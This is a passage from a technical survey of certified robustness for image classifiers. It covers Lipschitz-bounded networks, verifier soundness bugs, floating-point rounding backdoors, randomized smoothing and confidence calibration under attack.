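Here x′ is the attacked image and D is the same measure of difference as in TRADES. AD-CERT reached 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.7% and 35.8% at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is somewhat lower than CC-Dist's, and its certified accuracy is slightly higher.

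Melis and colleagues also ran both methods with the same teacher and settings, and AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.4 percentage points higher than CC-Dist's. But they had chosen those settings for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist certified 59.8% of images in their test, compared with 64.4% in De Palma's. Much of the difference may therefore come from the tuning or the teacher. The benefit of having a teacher is also uncertain, because one of the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues tuned reached 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 without one. However, that network was chosen from many runs, while De Palma's figures are averages.

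### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to build the network so that its scores can only change slowly. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

distance between F(x) and F(x′) ≤ L · distance between x and x′

and no smaller number would do. Any larger number is also a valid limit, but gives weaker guarantees.

For ℓ2 distance, the limit leads directly to a certified radius. If an attacker moves the input by r, the list of scores moves by at most L·r. The margin falls fastest when the correct score drops and one other score rises by the same amount. Each then changes by L·r/√2, so the margin falls by √2·L·r. The label cannot change as long as this is less than the margin, which gives

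certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

With L = 1, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. The calculation uses only the scores from one run of the network and doesn't require a verifier.

A large margin guarantees little robustness without a limit on the Lipschitz constant L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L limited to 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

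Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, but multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. The product is often far too high because consecutive layers may stretch different directions the most. Designers therefore use orthogonal weights, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Some add a penalty during training for weights that are not orthogonal, and others calculate the weights with a formula that always makes them orthogonal.

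In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead start with orthogonal weights and make every training step a small rotation. To combine information from different parts of the image, their network moves some of each position's values to neighbouring positions, which also leaves lengths unchanged. Because these operations need little computation, Hu and colleagues could train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Earlier networks of this type in their ImageNet comparison had at most 86 million.

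| Test | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These are strong results for deterministic proofs, especially on ImageNet, but the smallest radius, 36/255 in ℓ2, is tiny. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of that radius contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 0.65/255, so the 81.7% cannot be compared with the certified accuracies at 2/255 or 8/255.

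The same idea works for ℓ∞ distance with different building blocks. Melis and colleagues report that SortNet, a network designed for that distance, has 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is well above the ReLU networks, but SortNet is behind the best of them at 2/255. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

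### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

All the networks below were tested on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The teacher's certified accuracy was measured on only the first 500 test images.

| Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | not reported |
| De Palma's teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| De Palma's students, average | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
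| SortNet | 54.8% | not reported | 40.4% |

The best attacked accuracy is 33 points above the best certified accuracy, but the two networks' training differed in more than the loss function. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a much larger network than De Palma and added synthetic images. The teacher and its students share a design, so comparing them gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making a network verifiable. The students' clean accuracy was 23 points lower than the teacher's, and their attacked accuracy was 5 points lower.

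The students' certified accuracy is only 1.4 points below their accuracy under attack, so at this radius a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy of such networks very little, and any large improvement has to come from training. At 2/255 the gap is 6.2 points, which leaves more room for better verification.

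## How a proof of robustness can fail in practice

Certified accuracy is a reliable lower bound only if the certificates are right. A programming error can make a verifier report a false proof. A proof can also hold for a network that calculates with exact real numbers but not for the network in use, which rounds its results and so behaves slightly differently. Even a correct proof can concern a property that does not guarantee that the network's answer is right.

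### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are hard to test for false proofs because nobody knows the right answers to the hardest problems. If a verifier reports a proof and no other program finds a counterexample, the proof may be right, or a counterexample may exist but be hard to find. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, but these results later turned out to be unsound.

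Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided this difficulty by planting the counterexamples themselves. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it. The first part of their training loss is

max( 0, score of the correct class − score of the planted wrong class + 0.01 )

This reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01 at the planted point. A much larger lead made the point easier for attacks to find. The second part is PGD training, which removes mistakes elsewhere in the set. Training only on the newest attacks tended to bring old mistakes back, so Zhou and colleagues kept the attacks from the last 300 passes through the data.

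In one of the finished networks, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 from a correctly classified point, in a perturbation set of radius 0.5. Zhou and colleagues searched for the planted points with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They failed to find 206 of the 260 points planted in 26 small networks. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness for any of those 206 problems has a bug, because the planted point is a counterexample.

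Three well-known verifiers have reported false proofs. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each did this on ten problems when they split on ReLUs. All ten involved networks with an average-pooling layer, which slides a window across the image and outputs the average of the values inside it. Both verifiers used the same library, auto_LiRPA, which calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by less, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct if they share code.

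The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of 30 problems on three networks, two of them transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver but did not find the exact cause. The 2024 version and another verifier, PyRAT, reported no false proofs, though neither can handle the transformers.

Simpler programs have bugs too. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues that compares the margin with a Lipschitz constant. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The certifier calculated a far smaller Lipschitz constant for the altered network and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Among the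 10,000 test images, Tobler and colleagues found 8,682 that were certified as robust but had adversarial examples within that radius.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The common single-precision format has 24 binary digits, so above 16,777,216 (2 to the power 24) it cannot represent odd whole numbers. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

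(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In double precision, which has 53 binary digits, both orders give 1. The order in which a real network adds its numbers can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images the network processes at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to build networks that behave differently on different computers. They gave a digit classifier a unit that calculates the first sum above and connected the unit to a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

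Other backdoors depended on the order in which numbers were added. One network running on a graphics processor had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the precision backdoor when it was set to act in the format the verifier did not use. All ten found the backdoor in the network that depended on the number of images, but six missed a harder backdoor, and all ten missed the hardest. The hardest backdoor adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number, then subtracts the large number. In that order the result is 512, and a verifier that follows the same order gets exactly 512 as its bound. If the large number comes first, rounding discards every 1 and the result is 0.

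None of the eight computing environments in the study triggered the hardest backdoor, so that backdoor demonstrates a gap in the proofs more than a practical attack. All these attacks also require someone to design the weights. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not close the gap, because the deployed network would still perform a different calculation. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of operations in the deployed system and having the verifier follow them exactly, but they do not offer a verifier that does this.

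### Lipschitz certificates and rounding

Lipschitz certificates usually leave some room for error, because the Lipschitz constant tends to overstate how fast the scores can change. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this room is enough to absorb rounding errors. He used the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had written to replace the faulty one. It calculates with exact fractions, and they had proved its code correct for networks that do not round.

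Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image networks in single precision, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii people normally use.

Murray then deliberately changed the weights of a digit classifier, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors in the output layer are much larger. The network's accuracy was still 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, he found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to networks for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 led to 204 and 370 false certificates,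 respectively. There may be more, because the search did not cover every image.

Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem. Murray instead adds a separate allowance. If L now limits how fast the margin over a rival class can change, the check for that class becomes

margin > L · ε + E

where E is an upper limit on the effect of rounding at the input and everywhere within ε of it. The certifier can reduce E by first running the network in double precision and measuring the values that occur. The table gives the certified accuracy of four networks.

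| Test | ℓ2 radius | No allowance | With allowance | With measured values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |

The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it takes at most 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. In half precision, the allowance for rounding is so large that the check certifies nothing. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for single-precision rounding, certified 90.5% of MNIST images but at most 0.02% on the four other image tests in the comparison.

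Another option is to translate the network into ordinary program code and use a general software verifier that models rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports tests of seven such verifiers on 912 problems. Most runs ended without an answer. Of the 970 definite answers, 213 were wrong, though only 10 were false proofs and the rest false alarms.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

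Rounding also affects counterexamples. At VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Each extra counterexample accepted can contradict another verifier's proof, and with the tolerance the number of answers counted as incorrect rose from 62 to 495. One verifier, SobolBox, accounted for 437 of those.

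A tolerance can also change the problem. If an input may lie slightly outside the perturbation set, one verifier can correctly prove that the set contains no mistake while another correctly finds a mistake just outside it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the input to meet its limits exactly. They ran the network on each proposed counterexample with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and checked whether the output broke the property. If the output fell short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still received full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise other verifiers' proofs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime rounds too, so its results on the closest cases are reproducible but do not hold for every machine.

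### Proofs that a second program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To make a proof of robustness checkable, a verifier can write down every case it considered and the calculation that settles it. The two-unit network from the earlier sections, with c = 12, needs three cases. In the case where both units are on, the calculation is

margin = 12 − 3·x1 + x2 ≥ 12 − 9 − 2 = 1

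because x1 is at most 3 and x2 is at least −2. The verifier has to search for helpful cases, while the checker only confirms that the cases cover everything and that the arithmetic is right. A checker can therefore be much shorter than a verifier and can use exact fractions. If rounding inside the verifier led to a false proof, the check fails and the user gets a warning, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains.

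*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier, built on top of Marabou, that writes its proofs in a standard format so an independent checker can read them. More than 99% of the proofs passed the check. The verifier gave one wrong answer, and the failed check showed which steps could have caused it.

These proofs leave out the first stage, in which the verifier simplifies the network, and PICID handles only ReLU networks. The checker is mature but has not been formally proved correct. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for such proofs, and it is restricted to small networks because it lacks basic shortcuts that verifiers use. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proofs can also be enormous, because they have to record every case. Even a checked proof assumes that the network computes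 without rounding, according to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025).

Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, users have to trust most verifiers' proofs without an independent check.

### Verified certifiers and TorchLean

Researchers can also prove that the verifier's own code is correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is large and complex. Proving a single component correct is more realistic. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one part of the verifier VeRAPAk, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker for proofs about code.

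Tobler and colleagues were able to verify a whole certifier, also in Dafny, because a Lipschitz check is short. But it calculates with exact fractions, which is slow, and calculating the limits for their CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray's method does this in 19.5 seconds, using ordinary floating-point numbers and a proven limit on the rounding error. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, has confirmed his theory, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified.

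Even a perfect verifier can end up checking a network that differs from the one the developers trained. Developers usually train a network in one program and export it to a file for the verifier, and the exported version may handle image borders differently or leave out steps that did not run during the export. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses a single definition of the network, written in the proof assistant Lean, for training, running and verification. Lean can also check bounds calculated by faster outside programs. The system includes an exact model of single-precision arithmetic, so a proof can take rounding into account.

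George and colleagues' Lean system has produced only modest verification results so far. They certified a linear classifier on 318 of 360 test digits, which were 8-by-8-pixel images, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02. On 30 harder MNIST problems, the bounds calculated in Lean proved 6. An outside program proved 13, but Lean had not checked those results. Modelling rounding exactly is also very slow. One step in designing a controller took about 20 minutes this way, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

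TorchLean also relies on assumptions about the hardware. Lean does not prove that code for graphics processors matches the definition of the network, and it cannot prove properties of its own fast floating-point numbers, which the 30 MNIST checks used. George and colleagues list these assumptions, so a user can see what still needs testing.

### Correct proofs of the wrong property

A certificate covers only the points within a set distance of one input. For the two-unit network with c = 12, no point within 3 of (0, 1) is misclassified, but (3.3, −2.3), which is only slightly farther away, has a margin of −0.2 and is misclassified. The certificate may also fail to cover changes that the chosen distance measures badly, such as a rotation or a sticker.

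A larger radius cannot remove this limit. A classifier that uses more than one label must switch between them somewhere, and it cannot be robust at inputs close to the switch. Tobler and colleagues conclude that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere. High certified accuracy on test images therefore does not guarantee that the classifier will be robust at the next image. A Lipschitz check is fast enough to run on every new input, so a system can still check whether its current answer is certified.

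A certificate of robustness does not show that the network's answer is correct. The usual definition requires only that the network give every nearby input the same label as the original, and that label may be wrong. Murray's results for HIGGS, a particle-physics task with two classes, show how common this can be. Without the rounding allowance, the certifier approved 82.9% of the test inputs, but only 62.7% were both certified and correctly classified. About a quarter of the certificates were therefore for wrong answers, and the certifier approved 72% of the network's mistakes. Certified accuracy excludes these cases, but calculating it requires the correct labels, which someone using the network on new inputs does not have.

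Hand-written properties can leave gaps too. A proof of an ACAS Xu property does not cover dangerous encounters that nobody thought to describe. The standard test also checks six of the properties on only one network each, so a proof of one of these does not cover the other 44 networks.

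## Statistical guarantees from random noise

The proofs described so far use a network's weights, which makes them practical mostly for small networks or for networks designed for such proofs. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that this label cannot change within a certain ℓ2 distance of the input. Their formula for the distance applies to any classifier. Two earlier groups had proved smaller distances for the same procedure.

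### From votes to a radius

The original network is the base classifier, and the majority vote over its answers is the smoothed classifier. The noise in each input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the base classifier gives noisy copies of the input one particular label with probability at least p, and p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then returns that label at every point closer to the input than

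R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

As before, a share p of a standard normal distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the input, so an attacker who moves the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r. The base classifier gives labels other than the majority label to at most a share 1 − p of the original cloud. Those labels reduce the majority label's share of the moved cloud most if they lie where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original. For normal noise, this ratio of densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the attack. In the worst case, the majority label therefore fills a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attack.

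The wall cuts off a share 1 − p of the original cloud, so its distance from the input is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is 0.58 in the example. After an attack of length 0.3, at least 87% of the copies are still on the correct side. The majority can change only when the centre of the cloud reaches the wall.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict the distance to an ordinary network's nearest mistake. For a smoothed classifier, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance, because a flat boundary is the worst case. No one can prove a larger radius from p alone, since a base classifier with a flat boundary at exactly that distance would produce the same votes.

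Smoothing does not make the base classifier robust. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, and an attack of length 0.58 moves the noisy copies very little by comparison. The majority vote over these copies can be stable even if the base classifier has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.01.

A slightly longer formula also uses an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up label:

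R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

Most researchers set q = 1 − p, which gives the first formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this simplification certifies nothing when p is one half or less, although the longer formula can still certify a radius. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, the longer formula gives a radius of 0.09.

### The ceiling set by sampling

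Nobody can calculate the label probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 new copies to count how often it occurred. A standard confidence bound then gives a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the guessed label, the bound is 0.989, and using it instead of the observed 0.99 lowers R from 0.58 to 0.57.

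The bound matters more when the votes are nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the base classifier might give another label to a few copies that nobody drew. The most the test can then establish is

p ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

which gives R = 0.95. No image can receive a larger radius at this noise level and number of samples.

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Largest radius with σ = 0.25 |
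|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 |

The ceiling is proportional to σ, so doubling the noise raises it far more than taking ten times as many samples would. But more noise makes the image harder to recognise.

### Results on ImageNet

Smoothing works well only if the base classifier can recognise noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified 45.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 when the base classifier was trained on noisy images, but only 0.2% when it was trained on clean ones.

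In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy photographs, and their smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. At a radius of 1, an attacker can change ten pixels by 80 brightness levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of it. The early denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 33%. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model and raised the figure to 71.1%, without training either network. They ran the diffusion model for a single step. Running it for many steps,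 as is usual, produced sharper pictures but often added details that changed what the picture showed.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) combined the denoiser and classifier in one network. They first trained it to respond similarly to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then to classify noisy images. The network took about 1 millisecond per noisy copy, compared with 23 milliseconds for their version of the diffusion method. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let the noise level vary from image to image.

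| Method | Best clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | Copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 10,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 100,000 |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | 10,000 |

In the first three rows, the best noise level differs between radii, so the clean accuracy listed does not apply to every column. For Carlini and colleagues, clean accuracy falls to 60.0% at the noise level needed for radius 2.

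The 2022 results are still the best in the table at radii 0.5 and 1. Lei and colleagues report beating the diffusion method at every radius, but they compared against a version that used a smaller classifier and certified only 61.0% at radius 0.5. They also tested only 500 images, so their 51.2% at radius 1 has a sampling error of about 4 points either way. The 3-point gap at that radius may therefore be due to chance.

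Some papers summarise a method by its average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. A classifier that always answers "cat" has p = 1 on every picture of a cat, so its radius on those pictures is limited only by sampling. They also found that training methods had raised the average by improving robustness on easy images, while robustness on hard ones declined.

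### A different noise level for each image

With a fixed noise level, a designer has to choose between accuracy at small radii and having any certificates at large ones. Choosing the noise separately for each image to avoid this tradeoff can make a certificate false, because an attacker might move the input to a point where the system chooses a different noise level and gives a different answer. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives an example of such a false certificate.

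Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate holds if the noise level stays constant throughout the certified region. In their system, one smoothed network selects the noise level and certifies that selection within some radius, and a second smoothed network classifies the image using that noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and their error probabilities add together. On CIFAR-10, the system took about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing.

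On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 gave a clean accuracy of 74.4%, nearly the same as the system of Sun and colleagues. It gave higher certified accuracy up to radius 1.5 but certified nothing at radius 2, where their system certified 17.0%. Their system is useful when one classifier has to cover a wide range of radii.

### Reducing the number of samples

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. At that rate, the 50,000 pictures in the standard validation set would take one graphics processor about 64 days. *RRISE* (2026) notes that some methods save time by using fewer samples on easy inputs, but they still have to run the network on noisy copies of each new input.

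Stopping the sampling early saves time, and it is safe if the confidence bounds remain valid whenever the sampling stops. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a 2024 method that does this reduced the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy.

Replacing the sampling with a prediction is riskier. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote. For about a fifth of the test inputs, its predicted radius was larger than the one found by sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation, and states that their guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over inputs but not for each one.

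Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. They report 58.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, in 10.8 seconds per picture and without training on noise. But at σ = 0.5, a certificate for that radius requires at least 84% of noisy copies to receive the same label. When they ran noisy copies through a network trained only on clean pictures, 0.2% of pictures were correctly classified and met this requirement. Most of their certificates therefore seem to apply to the linear approximation rather than the majority vote that Cohen and colleagues proved robust.

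### Limits of the certificate

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so a system that certifies its answers this way but runs the base classifier once per input has no guarantee. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, also describes smoothing as certifying the smoothed classifier.

Returning a label takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying one. Using 100 copies of each ImageNet picture, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per picture and got 65% of the labels right. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

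An attacker can cause abstentions without leaving the certified radius. In the example with a radius of 0.58, an attack of length 0.57 could reduce the vote to about 52 copies out of 100. The true majority would be the same, but 100 copies would be too few to establish it. For a system that must always act, such as a car's braking system, an abstention could be as harmful as a wrong label.

Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. Hu and colleagues consider this too high for security-critical uses and add that reducing it takes many more samples. When the votes are unanimous, though, twice as many samples give the same radius with an error probability of one in a million, although no number of samples can reduce it to zero.

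Smoothing with Gaussian noise is much weaker against ℓ∞ changes. An attacker who can change each of the d input values by ε can move the input an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. For an ImageNet picture and ε = 4/255, this distance is 6.1, about three times the largest radius in the table above. On CIFAR-10, covering all changes of up to 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and covering changes of up to 8/255 requires 1.74.

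Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 picture gives a 56-by-56 picture with a quarter of the noise. The ℓ2 radius can then grow as fast as √d if the label depends on shapes large enough to survive the averaging. But *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that if a class occupies only a bounded region, the largest certifiable radius falls as the number of dimensions rises. Heavy noise can also make a narrow class disappear, because most noisy copies of its members land in other classes.

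### Comparison with deterministic proofs

Smoothing can certify networks that weren't designed to be certified. Carlini and colleagues, for example, combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million. The deterministic network of Hu and colleagues is larger, but they had to build a Lipschitz limit into every layer. Smoothing also limits how fast the vote can change, but the limit comes from the noise, so the weights can take any values.

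This freedom makes a large difference on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% certified and 77.1% clean accuracy, while the network of Hu and colleagues reached 22.4% and 41.0%. Part of the gap may come from training data, since the smoothed classifier used networks trained on additional images. In an earlier comparison, Cohen and colleagues used the same small network design for smoothing and for a deterministic method, and smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii.

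For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, the better method depends on the radius. After fine-tuning their classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. The deterministic method AD-CERT certified about as many, 65.1%, but its clean accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 91.2% for the smoothed classifier. At 8/255, the deterministic SortNet certifies 40.4%. Smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover changes of that size, and none of the smoothed networks that Carlini and colleagues compared certified more than 39.8% even at a radius of 1.

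A deterministic certificate is a stronger guarantee than one from smoothing. Jung and Szyller note that one counterexample within the certified radius refutes a certificate. But one false certificate in a thousand does not discredit smoothing, because it is within the stated error rate.

Among deterministic methods, a Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network, while an exact verifier may take minutes on a small network and still not reach an answer. Smoothing takes 10,000 runs or more, but the number is known in advance and does not depend on how complicated the network is.

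## Whether a network's uncertainty can be trusted under attack

A classifier usually reports a confidence with its answer, and a person or program can use it to decide which answers to check. Most of the evidence indicates that attacks don't reliably lower this confidence. An early network misclassified digits altered with FGSM at an average confidence of 97.6%, and an attacker who targets the confidence itself can raise or lower it. If attacks did reliably lower it, a fragile network might still be safe to use, because most adversarial examples would be sent to a person to check.

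### What a confidence should mean

A network's confidence in an answer is normally the highest of its class probabilities, which it calculates from its scores with a softmax. A network is calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For example, suppose one bin has 600 answers with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another has 400 answers with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 68%. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.8 percentage points.

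A network's calibration depends on the inputs used to measure it, so a low calibration error on ordinary photographs does not imply a low error on attacked ones.

There are also two reasons to be uncertain. A blurred digit may be ambiguous however much anyone knows about digits, which is uncertainty from noisy data (aleatoric uncertainty). An unfamiliar kind of image is uncertain because the training data did not determine what the network should do with it, which is uncertainty from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, separate the two by comparing many networks that fit the training data:

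total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the single networks + their disagreement

If two networks both give a picture 50% for "cat" and 50% for "dog", the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it comes from the data. The average prediction and the total are the same if one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", but then all the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The softmax of a single network cannot show this disagreement.

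### High confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network becomes almost certain of its prediction when almost any input is multiplied by a large enough number, even if the result is unlike anything in its training data. The network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, and as the multiplier grows, the input eventually stays in one region. Every class's score then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others increases without limit, and the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. The theorem requires only the mild condition that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in such a region.

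The two-unit network from the earlier sections, with c = 12, behaves this way along the inputs (t, 0). Both units equal t, so the margin is 12 − 3t. The two classes tie at t = 4, and at t = 10 the softmax assigns the wrong class a probability above 99.9999%. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, only increases the t needed to reach the same confidence. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help either, because the network's confidence in the wrong class is high.

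Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it on random noise. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the noise had to be multiplied by a median factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. After they clipped the enlarged noise back to valid pixel values, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images.

They also tried to fix the problem by changing how the networks are trained. One method adds noise images to the training data and teaches the network to give all classes equal probability on them. A stronger method, ACET, first uses PGD to change each noise image so that the network's confidence rises. The table gives average confidences for the CIFAR-10 networks, all of which had a clean accuracy of about 91%.

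| Images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise changed to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

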